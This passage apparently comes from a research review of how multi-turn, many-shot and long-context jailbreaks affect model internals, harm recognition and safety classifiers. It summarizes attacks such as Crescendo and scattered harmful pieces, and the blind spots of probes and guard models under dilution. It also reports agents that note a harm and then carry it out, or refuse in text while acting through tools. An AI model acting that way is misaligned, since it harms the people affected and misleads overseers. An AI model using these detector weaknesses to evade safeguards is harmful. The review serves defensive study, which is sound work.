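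Separation was weak in early turns and much better in the middle and late ones, especially for the direction computed from conversations. The trend was clearest for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The paper shows its AUROC values only in charts, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge precisely.

Full context generally gave the best separation, and removing the history made it worse. The hidden state at the end of the message therefore seems to combine information from the message and the earlier turns. Compressing the conversation into one message also reduced separation, although the same change made almost no difference to the answer tokens in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study.

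The separation may partly reflect topic. Each harmful goal in the training data had a harmless partner on the same topic, but the test goals were not paired this way. The harmful test goals included weapons and fraud, while the harmless ones included roasting a turkey and turning off phone notifications. A direction that responded to sensitive subjects in general could therefore do well on this test. The conversation history could also raise the score regardless of what the last message asked for, and a two-by-two control addresses this problem.

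### Success is not the opposite of refusal

Husieva and Alvarez also compared the harm directions with a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they read at the token that ends the user's turn. The two kinds of direction were only weakly aligned. They conclude from this and the rising separation that multi-turn attacks work without weakening the harm signal.

The success-versus-failure direction is a poor substitute for a refusal direction. An attack counted as successful if the final answer scored at least 0.5 on StrongREJECT, which considers how useful the answer is as well as whether the model refused. A failed attack could therefore end in a refusal or in a vague answer that the model was willing to give. The direction also separated successful from failed attacks less well than the harm directions separated their own cases. As with Wu and colleagues' axes,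 a poorly estimated direction could explain the weak alignment.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that Llama-3-8B's score on a refusal direction fell from 2.35 to about zero within three turns of an attack. However, the wording of the request also changed, and ordinary harmless conversations score low too. One earlier turn is not enough to cause such a drop. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a detector based on a refusal signal flagged 93.0% of harmful requests presented alone and 89.5% of the same requests after one harmless exchange on a related topic.

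Husieva and Alvarez didn't intervene on the hidden states, so their study can't show whether the harm signal influenced the models' answers. They also don't report separate AUROCs for successful attacks. If failed attacks produced the strongest harm signals, the overall AUROC could be high even though the signal was weak when the model gave a harmful answer.

### How both findings can be true

A probe fitted to single exchanges can miss harm in a conversation that a refitted probe would detect. Suppose again that a hidden state has only two numbers. In single exchanges, harmful cases average (4, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the probe flags any state whose first number is above 2. In long conversations, harmful cases average (1, 3) and harmless ones (1, −1). The first number averages 1 in both groups, so the old probe flags neither. A probe refitted to conversations would use the second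 number and easily separate the two groups.

Husieva and Alvarez found some evidence of this kind of change. The direction computed from conversations had the highest AUROC overall and was more consistent across layers than the direction computed from single requests. Directions also transferred imperfectly between attack frameworks, and those from X-Teaming were nearly at right angles to the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes might therefore have missed a harm signal that had changed form. They could test this by training new probes on answers from escalating conversations and from harmless conversations of similar length.

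The two studies also report different quantities. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted how many tokens fell on the harmful side of a fixed boundary, and only in harmful conversations. Husieva and Alvarez used AUROC. If a long conversation lowered the scores of harmful and harmless answers equally, the count would fall but the AUROC would not.

A simple division between request and answer, where the model represents the user's message as harmful while its own answer looks harmless, is a less convincing explanation for the rest of the disagreement because other studies found shifts in the opposite direction at each position. In *GRAF* (2025), the hidden states of harmful requests moved slightly closer to those of harmless requests as more dialogue came before them. For answers, *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that jailbroken models often start near the harmless region at the end of the prompt and move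 towards the harmful region as they write. Chua and colleagues also saw the harm signal recover during the answer in some attacks. These studies used other attacks and probes, so they don't overturn either of the original results.

Separation may also improve in later turns simply because later messages state the harmful aim more explicitly, as Husieva and Alvarez point out. An early message might ask about the history of a weapon and a late one about how to assemble it. The late message would probably be easier to classify from the text alone, too. The AUROC could therefore rise even if the conversation had weakened the model's response to harm, as long as the messages became explicit fast enough to compensate.

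Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the words fixed while they changed the context. Researchers could do the same for requests by placing an identical final message, and a matched harmless one, after shorter and longer parts of the same successful attack. Until someone does this, the most likely interpretation is that late messages in an escalation still carry information about harm, but in a somewhat different form from isolated harmful requests. It is still unknown whether that information is as strong as it would be without the conversation.

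This would also help explain why circuit breakers transfer poorly, since they learn to disrupt the hidden states of single harmful exchanges. *X-Boundary* (2025) proposes defending against multi-turn attacks by training the model to push harmful states away from those of sensitive but safe questions, such as how a drug damages the body. It reports better resistance to these attacks with little loss of usefulness.

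### Short windows and full histories

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) found that a detector on Llama-3.1-8B did worse when it saw more of the conversation, although more context should help if harmful intent builds up over time. However, their detector used an unusual kind of internal signal.

Their detector, GradSafe, measures how the model's parameters would have to change for it to reply "Sure". For a text $x$, the score is

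$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x, \text{Sure}),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the reply "Sure" a low probability, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is its gradient with respect to a chosen set of parameters. $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient for a set of known harmful requests. A high score means that the gradient for $x$ is similar to $g_{\text{unsafe}}$. Because the score depends on how the parameters would have to change to make "Sure" more likely, it may reflect the model's tendency to refuse $x$ as much as the harmfulness of $x$.

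To apply GradSafe to a conversation, Sheta and Masoudi scored every run of one, two, three or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They also scored all the user's messages together. They left out the model's replies, since they wanted a detector that works before the model has written anything. For the harmless cases they used 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The table gives the AUROCs:

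| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Three messages | All messages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 537 human-written attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 149 successful Crescendo attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 537 human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On Llama, human-written attacks were easiest to detect when each message was checked separately. This held even in conversations with at least seven user messages, where the AUROC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the full set. Sheta and Masoudi attribute the difference to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the overall gradient away from the reference. But on Qwen there was a slight trend in the other direction, with results not far above chance, so dilution isn't a general rule.

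The Crescendo results are more troubling because an AUROC of 0.31 means that successful attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. Crescendo messages tend to be neutral and formal, and much of the harmful material appears in the model's replies, which the detector did not process.

Husieva and Alvarez found some of their clearest separation with Crescendo, on models that included this version of Llama. They took hidden states from full conversations, including the replies, and also derived their best direction from conversations, whereas GradSafe's reference came from single harmful requests. Building that reference from multi-turn attacks may not close the gap alone. In a small pilot with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, a reference built this way did slightly worse than the original, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.78.

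The choice of harmless conversations also had a large effect on the results. When Sheta and Masoudi used 183 AI-written conversations about everyday subjects such as cooking and travel, the three-message detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 on human-written attacks. But a threshold that flagged 9% of those conversations flagged 91% of the real harmless conversations, though some of the real ones contained jailbreak templates or role-play that looked adversarial. Husieva and Alvarez also generated their harmless conversations, so the separation they found might be smaller with real ones.

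### Measuring change between turns

Another approach is to measure how the hidden state moves during the conversation. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, tested this on AI agents allowed to share only some of the private information they held. In one scenario, an agent was allowed to tell an insurance company about a patient's latest hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history. The attacker tried to extract the forbidden information over many turns.

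They call the change from one turn to the next the *activation velocity*. They train a probe on these changes, which gives a direction $w$, and then add up the movement along it. If $a_k$ is the hidden state after the user's $k$-th message, the total after $t$ messages is

$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t}(a_k-a_{k-1})\cdot w = (a_t-a_0)\cdot w.$$

Adding up the changes in score along $w$ cancels the intermediate scores, leaving only the last score minus the first. If the scores are 1, 4, 2 and 6, the changes are 3, −2 and 4, which add up to 5, the same as 6 minus 1. The total therefore can't distinguish a slow escalation from a sudden jump with the same start and end. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that it doesn't preserve the full path. The method is distinctive because its probe learns from individual steps.

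Training a probe on individual steps may help it handle new attacks, but the evidence is thin. On Qwen2.5-32B, a probe trained this way caught every Crescendo attack and raised one false alarm on the original test conversations. A probe trained on the total change made no errors on the original conversations but missed two Crescendo attacks.

On GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, the step-trained probes detected every insurance attack in the original style within three turns. Attacks in other styles sometimes took up to seven turns to detect. Detection this early suggests that the hidden states contain signs of an attack well before it ends. These signs could include the attacker's manner as well as the aim, since each scenario's dataset contained only 80 conversations.

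Das and Fioretto also tested attacks that split one harmful request into several harmless-looking questions. Unlike the privacy scenarios, these attacks covered many kinds of harm, including hate speech and criminal advice. On six models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, the probes classified more than 80% of conversations correctly after three turns, and more than 90% in the best case. This is encouraging for gradual escalation, where no single message has to be explicitly harmful either. But the probes may again have learned to recognize split requests rather than the harmful goal.

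Das and Fioretto trained a general harm probe on harmful and harmless single requests, then tested it on single-turn privacy attacks against GPT-OSS-20B. Its accuracy never exceeded 65%, while probes trained for the insurance scenario were close to 100% accurate in most layers. The model's hidden states clearly distinguished the cases, but the general probe did not detect the difference.

The specialized probes may have relied heavily on subject matter. On Qwen2.5-32B, another detector combined probes that each recognized questions about one forbidden detail, such as a diagnosis. It reached 98% accuracy at its best layer without any training on whether a disclosure was appropriate.

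## What do models say when asked whether the request is harmful?

When researchers ask a model whether a request is harmful, it often answers correctly even if it would carry out the same request. The model seems to recognize the harm but disregard it, though its answer depends heavily on how researchers ask. Very few studies, if any, seem to question a model inside a many-shot or escalation context. Most of the evidence comes from related settings, such as agents that operate computers and phones.

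### Three ways of asking

Researchers can ask the question in the jailbreak context or in a fresh one that contains either the request alone or the whole conversation as a transcript.

| Where they ask | What a correct verdict shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same context, after the request | The model can identify the harm despite the preceding text | The question prompts the model to consider harm, and the examples may affect the form of its answer |
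| Fresh context, request alone | The model can identify the harm in the request itself | The text that led to the harmful answer is gone |
| Fresh context, full transcript | The model can identify the harm when it reads the conversation as an outsider | The verdict may reflect the examples and not the final request |

Asking the model within the jailbreak context whether the request is harmful comes closest to testing recognition during a jailbreak, but wrong answers are hard to interpret. After 256 exchanges in which an assistant complied, the model may continue the pattern and start explaining how to do what the user asked. It may also open with a word of agreement that a researcher counts as "yes". Researchers can check for this by asking an unrelated question in the same format, such as whether the request mentions a vehicle. If the model gets that wrong too, its answer about harm is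 weak evidence of whether it recognized the request as harmful.

Showing the model only the request is almost pointless for many-shot contexts, because the model already refuses that request on its own. The reply inversion task used this method to ask models about harm, which suited its purpose of separating harm from refusal. For escalation contexts, this method can make recognition look worse than it is, because a model is correct to call "now write that out in full" harmless when it can't see the earlier turns.

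When a model judges a transcript that includes the earlier turns, 256 harmful dialogues make the conversation look harmful whether or not the final request is. Suppose a model calls the conversation harmful 98% of the time when the final request is harmful and 95% of the time when it is harmless. The final request accounts for only 3 percentage points, so the 98% alone would make the model seem much better at recognizing harmful requests than it is. Researchers therefore need to test a matched harmless request after the same history, as they do with probes. In-context examples can also cause errors in safety classifiers that read the whole conversation.

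### Judging its own replies

A model may also judge an action more leniently if the action appears in its own earlier turn. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. They asked each model to rate the same action in a fresh context, as part of the user's message, and again after the turn in which the assistant took it.

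In a coding test, the model's ratings separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, but 0.92 when the model rated code from its own previous turn. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was strongest when the model had generated the action itself, and often much weaker when another model had.

This matters more for escalation contexts, where the model wrote the earlier replies, than for many-shot contexts, where the attacker wrote them. In an escalation, asking the model in the same context could therefore make it look worse at recognizing harm than it is. However, Khullar and colleagues did not test long conversations, and the models they tested rated actions, not requests.

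### When the question gives the answer away

Asking about harm can change what a model does next. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines ordinary tasks in which the user supplies harmful material. When the prompt told models to do a safety check first, harmful responses fell below 5% in several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The paper suggests that without the check, models may complete the task without noticing what the material is. But they may have noticed the harm anyway, and the check may have made them give it more weight when deciding how to respond.

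Some prompts tell the model that there is harm to find. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five open models (12 to 70 billion parameters) on two versions of each scenario. One asked the model to identify a harm and recommend protections, and the other asked for help committing it. The same model did both in 4% of cases about human trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. The models could explain these harms well when asked about them, but almost half of the requests for help used engineering language, such as "design" or "architecture", and a model could miss the harm in that wording.

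Asking a model why a request is harmful can help check whether it recognizes the harm. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights linked to refusal from Qwen2.5-14B and then asked it to explain why certain requests were harmful. For one request, which sought a message encouraging suicide, the pruned model cited a supposed typo. It accepted the premise that the request was harmful but did not identify the harm.

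*ManagerBench* (2025) used a more neutral question. It asked models which of two options was more harmful, on a scale where 1 meant the option serving a business goal was much worse and 4 meant no difference. Humans averaged 2.14 and the models between 1.07 and 2.99, so they broadly agreed that the business option was more harmful. Many of the models still chose harmful options when they had to decide. However, even this question directed the models' attention to harm, while the decision task also gave them a goal to pursue.

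The way a question is asked can also keep a model from showing that it recognizes harm. In an example from *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024), Claude 2.1 replied that it lacked the context to classify a plainly violent text. When asked to repeat the text, it declined because the content was harmful.

### Agents that answer "stop" and carry on

Zhou and colleagues' SEAM benchmark, which tests agents that operate a computer, provides the most detailed comparison of verdicts and actions. The user's instruction and each page the agent sees are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. In one task, the agent must book a spa session for a client named Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task has a harmless version that differs in one fact, such as a 32 °C pool.

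In a separate test, the researchers showed the same models all of a task's pages together and asked whether to proceed or stop. This resembles showing a transcript in a fresh context. They then compared each verdict with what the agent did when it carried out the task itself:

| Model | STOP verdicts on harmful tasks | Harm carried out where the verdict was STOP | Harm carried out where it was PROCEED |
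|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking | 94% | 48% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, thinking | 97% | 16% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, thinking | 90% | 40% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no thinking | 62% | 68% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, no thinking | 73% | 62% | 94% |

With thinking on, meaning that the model writes out reasoning before it answers, the agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. The same models had answered STOP on 81% to 89% of the tasks where they did so. That figure was bound to be high because they had answered STOP on 90% to 97% of all the harmful tasks, so it is not strong evidence that the agents disregarded their verdicts. Agents were much less likely to carry out a harm when the verdict was STOP than when it was PROCEED, though with thinking on there were only 12 to 45 PROCEED verdicts per model.

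When the models answer without thinking, their verdicts are much weaker evidence of recognition. They answered STOP on 62% to 73% of harmful tasks but also on 38% to 44% of the harmless twins, a difference of only 23 to 29 percentage points. Many of these STOP answers must reflect general caution. With thinking, the models answered STOP on only 9% to 15% of the harmless twins.

The agents' written reasoning is better evidence in one respect, because they wrote it without being asked about harm. In 81% to 87% of the runs in which the thinking 1017 build caused harm, it had written down the conflict before confirming. One agent noted that ordering a paraffin-based ointment for a man who smokes in bed was dangerous and that it should not complete the task, but it confirmed the order three steps later.

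Zhou and colleagues describe this as the agent forming a judgment and then overriding it. The agent may instead have lost the judgment, because their set-up did not pass reasoning from earlier steps back to the model. A warning written at step 2 was no longer in the model's input at step 5.

### Asking just before the action

In the same study, the researchers also asked agents this question in the middle of a task. They replayed runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the page where the next click would confirm the booking. They let one copy continue right away, but before the other continued, they asked it whether the action should go ahead.

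Agents answered STOP far less often than in a fresh context. When the fact about the person was on the current page, they answered STOP in 29% of harmful tasks without thinking and 45% with thinking. When they had read the fact earlier, in an email, the rate was between 2% and 14%. Between 13% and 24% of the responses contained no usable verdict, mostly because the agent continued the task instead of giving a verdict, for example by going back to the email. Harmful examples in a many-shot context might also keep a model from answering in the requested format.

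Part of the drop comes from selection, since agents that had already stopped never reached the confirmation page. Agents also kept only the current screenshot and the two before it, so a fact from an early email may no longer have been in the input. In a long jailbreak, the earlier text usually stays in the context window. The low rates are therefore a poor estimate of what would happen there.

Asking agents for a verdict just before they acted reduced harmful confirmations from 76% to 64% with thinking and from 92% to 86% without. With thinking on, agents that correctly answered STOP usually followed that verdict, going on to confirm in only 14 of 66 cases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents fail at this point mainly because they do not carry the relevant fact forward, which is closer to failing to recognize the harm than to disregarding it.

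The proprietary models carried out far fewer of the harms. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none, and GPT-6.1-sol at low effort carried out 3.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 also left about a fifth of the harmless twins unfinished, mostly because it stopped to raise a concern.

An agent can object to a request and still carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found 219 cases across six models in which the agent refused a request in its text but carried out the forbidden action through a tool call. These cases occurred even with instructions that reinforced safety. They come closer to showing that a model disregards its own objection than a verdict from a separate session does, because the refusal and the action are in the same response.

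### Phone agents

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, found a large gap between how often models judged requests harmful and how often they refused them, without any jailbreak. They gave phone-operating agents plain instructions for tasks such as posting abuse, running scams or buying dangerous materials. For 144 of these tasks, they kept the system prompt and screenshot but changed the user's message to ask whether the task was harmful. They also asked this about 144 ordinary phone tasks.

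| Model | Misuse tasks judged harmful | Refused at the first step | Ordinary tasks judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 96.5% | 37.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 2.2% | 99.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 7.5% | 84.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 0% | 100% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 0% | 100% |

The refusal rates come from a larger set of 1,381 tasks, but models refused at some step about as often on the 144 tasks. The researchers also rated the explanations that two of the models gave for correct verdicts. Qwen3.5-Plus averaged 4.2 out of 5 and GUI-Owl 3.8, so these models usually identified the actual harm.

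Counting only refusals at the first step can understate how often an agent eventually refuses. When GPT-5.4-medium operated a real phone, it refused 76% of 50 tasks at some point. The ordinary tasks were also easy to tell apart from the misuse tasks, because they were not harmless versions of them.

Sun and colleagues then selected neurons in GUI-Owl and UI-TARS that were more active on harmful than on harmless text questions. These neurons were much more active when the model judged a misuse task than when it received the same task as an instruction. The researchers conclude that the agent format suppresses safety-related activity. However, they did not measure the neurons while the model judged a harmless task, so they cannot rule out that the word "harmful" in the question raised the activity by itself.

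Asking each model to reflect on its output and refuse if it was harmful raised refusals from 8.3% to 95.1% in Seed-2.0-Pro and from 2.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3.5-Plus. The paper's text calls the effect on the small open models insubstantial, but its results show refusals rising from 0% to 47.9% in GUI-Owl and to 28.5% in UI-TARS. AutoGLM reached only 4.9%, although it had judged 60.4% of the misuse tasks harmful when asked separately. It may have judged its own output too leniently, or its training may have left it with little ability to refuse.

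This gap appears without a long context, so a study of many-shot contexts would first have to measure it with no examples in the prompt. Only an increase over that baseline could be an effect of the context.

### Reasoning written during long conversations

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can check whether it recognizes a request as harmful without asking it. Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026), in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, used one model to try to get dangerous information from three small reasoning models over 15 turns. The attacker's aim was explicit from the start, so the attacks relied on persistence rather than gradual escalation. Three other models labelled the reasoning and the visible answer separately as safe or unsafe, and the study used the majority label for each.

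Depending on the model and its instructions, the reasoning was safe but the answer unsafe in 2.4% to 13.8% of all turns. The share of unsafe answers that followed safe reasoning is more relevant to disregard:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Share with safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 484 | 26% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Mini | 223 | 42% |
| Qwen-4B-Thinking | 957 | 27% |

Kasu and colleagues report that the safe reasoning often discussed the need to refuse. In those turns, the model had evidently recognized the harm, at least in its text, and still gave a harmful answer. But the judges did not have to check whether the reasoning mentioned harm, so reasoning could also count as safe when the model had failed to recognize the danger. Unsafe reasoning is just as ambiguous, since a model can describe a request as dangerous and then plan how to fulfil it. The shares therefore don't measure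 how often models recognized harm and disregarded it.

The judges were also small models that read each text without the earlier turns, though those turns might have changed its meaning. These conversations would be much more informative with more specific labels, such as the *HarmThoughts* labels for naming a risk and then overriding it.

### Models retrained to comply

Retraining offers another way to test whether a model can comply with harmful requests and still report that they are harmful. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) altered the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways and compared the altered copies with the original models. They trained some copies to imitate harmful answers and others by reinforcement learning, with rewards for harmful answers. In the rest, they edited the weights to remove a refusal direction, a method called *abliteration*.

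All the altered models complied with nearly every harmful request. The researchers then showed the models the requests alone in a fresh context and asked how much each one violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether it sought practical help with causing harm. They read the answers from the probabilities the models assigned to fixed letter labels, so a model could not spoil the measurement by ignoring the answer format.

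The models trained by reinforcement learning judged the requests much as the original models did, while those trained to imitate harmful answers did far worse. The abliterated Llama stayed close to the original, and the abliterated Qwen fell between the original and the imitation-trained models. So a model can comply with almost every harmful request and still correctly judge that it is harmful, but some kinds of training also make that judgment less accurate.

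That damage may not be specific to harm. After imitation training, Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, so it may have lost the ability to handle the questions at all. The researchers also asked these three questions only about harmful requests, so a model that gave every request the highest rating would have looked as good as one that recognized harm.

Kabir and Tiganj next added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering it. They scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5:

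| Training | Qwen, direct request | Qwen, with reflection | Llama, direct request | Llama, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Imitation of harmful answers | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The paper concludes that reflection works when the model has kept its ability to judge harm, and that the imitation-trained models barely respond to it. This fits the results for Qwen but not for Llama, where reflection lowered the score by 2.4 points after imitation training and by 2.3 after reinforcement learning. A model that judged harm poorly in the first test could therefore still respond to a reminder.

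Of the three methods, imitation training is the most similar to a many-shot context, since both pair harmful questions with harmful answers. If Chen and colleagues are right that many-shot examples act like temporary fine-tuning, a model might become less able to report harm while the examples are in its context. Asking the model about the request alone could not detect this, because the examples would no longer be in the context.

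## When does a long context hide the harm from the model?

A long context is most likely to hide harm when no single passage states it and the model has to infer the harmful aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models, including older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The models almost never fulfilled a harmful request that was stated outright, but they often did when they had to infer the same aim from pieces scattered through the context.

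The experiment started with 100 harmful requests. In one condition, the request appeared word for word in the input. In the others, the input held only pieces of it, none of which stated the whole aim. With some sets of pieces, the model only had to combine them, while with others it also had to supply a missing link. The final message was always the same neutral question. The request or its pieces appeared either alone or among 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from unrelated books.

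A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5, which meant the answer completely fulfilled the harmful request, counted as unsafe. The "safe" rates below therefore include partial help and failures to understand the task, as well as refusals.

| Model | Stated, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
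| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 56% | 42% |

When models had to infer the harmful aim, they responded safely 52% to 60% of the time on average with no added text and 40% to 45% at 64,000 tokens, depending on how the pieces fitted together. Most of the loss in safety therefore came from the need to infer the aim. Adding 16,000 tokens lowered the average by another 12 percentage points, and extending the text to 64,000 lowered it by only 1 more. Length had a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B, but Qwen3-Next became safer as the text grew. Gemini 3 Flash also fulfilled many more of the stated requests in long inputs, so inferring the aim was not its only problem.

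### Could the models put the pieces together?

A model that can't find the pieces can't fulfil the request, so retrieval failures should make a model look safer in this test. Fu and colleagues still had to check whether the models could work out the aim, because a model can't recognize an aim as harmful without first working out what it is.

Three of the models were given harmless aims broken up in the same way, and they reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length. With the most demanding sets of pieces at 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed every harmless aim, while its safe rate for harmful ones was 40%. The accuracies all come in steps of 5 points, so these test sets were probably small, but the contrast is much too large to be explained by small samples.

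Language models often have trouble using information from the middle of a long input. To see whether this affected the results, Fu and colleagues placed the pieces in different quarters of the text, and GPT-OSS-120B's safe rate barely changed. Spacing had more effect. The model's safe rate averaged 86% when the pieces were next to each other and 68% when they were spread through the whole text. For GPT-OSS-20B, the two rates were almost equal. Perhaps the larger model recognizes the harm more easily when the pieces are adjacent, though the experiment can't separate recognition from the other steps.

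A limitation is that the pieces contained much of the harmful procedure, so a model could combine them into a summary without representing what the procedure was for. The harmless test shows that the models can work out an aim, but not that they did so each time they gave a harmful answer. The harm was also not always well hidden, as 54% of the sets had at least one piece that contained some sign of it.

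### Missed harm or disregarded harm?

Fu and colleagues also examined the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B wrote before answering, using inputs of 16,000 tokens. They sorted the unsafe cases into those where the model failed to identify the harm and those where it gave a warning and complied anyway:

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 73% | 20% |
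| Medium | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| High | 76% | 13% | 10% |

The model did not identify the harm in 78% of the unsafe cases at low effort and in a little over half at medium and high effort. This is probably the most direct evidence of recognition failure in a long context, though the model also often gave a warning and then complied.

The low-effort figure is the least certain because the reasoning at that setting averaged only 311 characters, or about 50 words. That leaves little room to mention harm, even if the model's hidden states encode it. Fu and colleagues did not examine those states. A probe just after the model combines the pieces would help show whether the model represented the harm without mentioning it.

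Some of the longer reasoning looks more like disregard for the harm than failure to notice it. In one medium-effort example, the model wrote that it should not give step-by-step instructions for wrongdoing, decided that describing the procedure was allowed, and then described it. The judge scored the answer 4, so it counted as safe under the study's strict rule.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) developed the categories that Fu and colleagues used, and applied them to single jailbreak prompts that don't rely on length. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, the model had noted the risk before complying. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 94%. Most often, the model assumed that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable. Scattering the harm seems to produce more recognition failures than an ordinary jailbreak does, though the comparison is rough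 because the two studies used different models and judges.

More reasoning helped most in long inputs. At 64,000 tokens, when GPT-OSS-120B had to infer the harmful aim, its rate of safe responses rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without added text, it rose from 72% to 92%. This fits the idea that the model needs more reasoning to notice the harm after assembling the pieces. But extra reasoning could also help a model respond safely to harm it has already noticed, and GPT-OSS-120B became less likely to warn about the harm and then comply.

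A system prompt asking the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information also raised the safe rate for inferred aims from 20% to 76% in GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 78% to 99% in GPT-5.2. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 refused 13% of harmless but sensitive requests instead of 2%, while GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer. As with Anthropic's warnings around many-shot prompts, the improvement doesn't show whether the models had failed to recognize the harm or had recognized it and disregarded it, since either could have been the case.

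*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, tried to score separately how often models miss harm and how often they recognize it but still respond unsafely. It gave models inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and a choice of four responses. Two showed awareness of the harm, and only one of those was safe. Llama-3.1-8B chose an aware response 63% of the time and the safe one 43%, so in about 20% of cases it picked the response that showed awareness but was unsafe. The remaining 37% include cases where it misunderstood the task or missed the relevant passage. Choosing from a list is much easier than noticing harm unprompted, because one of the options already points out the risk.

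### Dilution in safety classifiers

Recognition failures are easier to study in safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, because they only produce a verdict. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of these classifiers, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting. They placed short harmful and harmless samples in unrelated Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words.

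*Unsafe recall*, the share of harmful samples that a classifier flags, fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The share of harmless samples that the classifiers correctly passed hardly changed on average. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B held up best, with unsafe recall falling from 84% to 69%. Llama Guard 3 fell from 66% to 15%, and WildGuard from 86% to almost zero.

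As inputs of this kind get longer, the harmful part becomes a smaller share of the text, which the researchers call *dilution*. To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, they made a second set of inputs by repeating the harmful sample until it filled the whole length. Recall fell from 76% to 25% with harmless padding, but only from 85% to 68% with repeated harmful text.

So length alone caused a drop of about 18 points, compared with 51 for length and dilution together. If the effects add up, dilution accounts for about two thirds of the drop. That estimate is rough, since repetition also gives a classifier many more chances to detect the harm.

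Dilution explains some losses in harmless contexts less well. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added Wikipedia passages to harmful requests and gave them to five classifiers. Five passages changed 11% of the verdicts on average, mostly from right to wrong. But a single passage caused most of the harm to accuracy, and in most of the classifiers ten passages caused little more, although they made the request a much smaller share of the text. Harmless text around a request may make it look more innocent, however long that text is.

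### From attention to score to verdict

Chen, Wu and Hu then examined the internals of six of the classifiers. These classifiers process the whole input and classify it from the last token, which has to get information about the harmful passage through attention. A token's attention weights sum to 1, so more padding leaves less attention for the rest of the text.

Suppose a harmful passage has 128 words, and each of them attracts 100 times as much attention as a word of padding. With $n$ words of padding, the passage receives

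$$\frac{100 \times 128}{100 \times 128 + n}$$

of the attention. In a text of 256 words, $n$ is 128 and the result is 99%. In a text of 32,768 words, $n$ is 32,640 and the result is 28%. The passage's share of the words has dropped from 50% to 0.4%, a factor of 128, but its share of the attention has dropped by a factor of only 3.5.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the real classifiers behaved similarly. Attention to the harmful text fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest inputs. The classifiers still gave each harmful word more attention than each padding word, but not by enough to offset the amount of padding.

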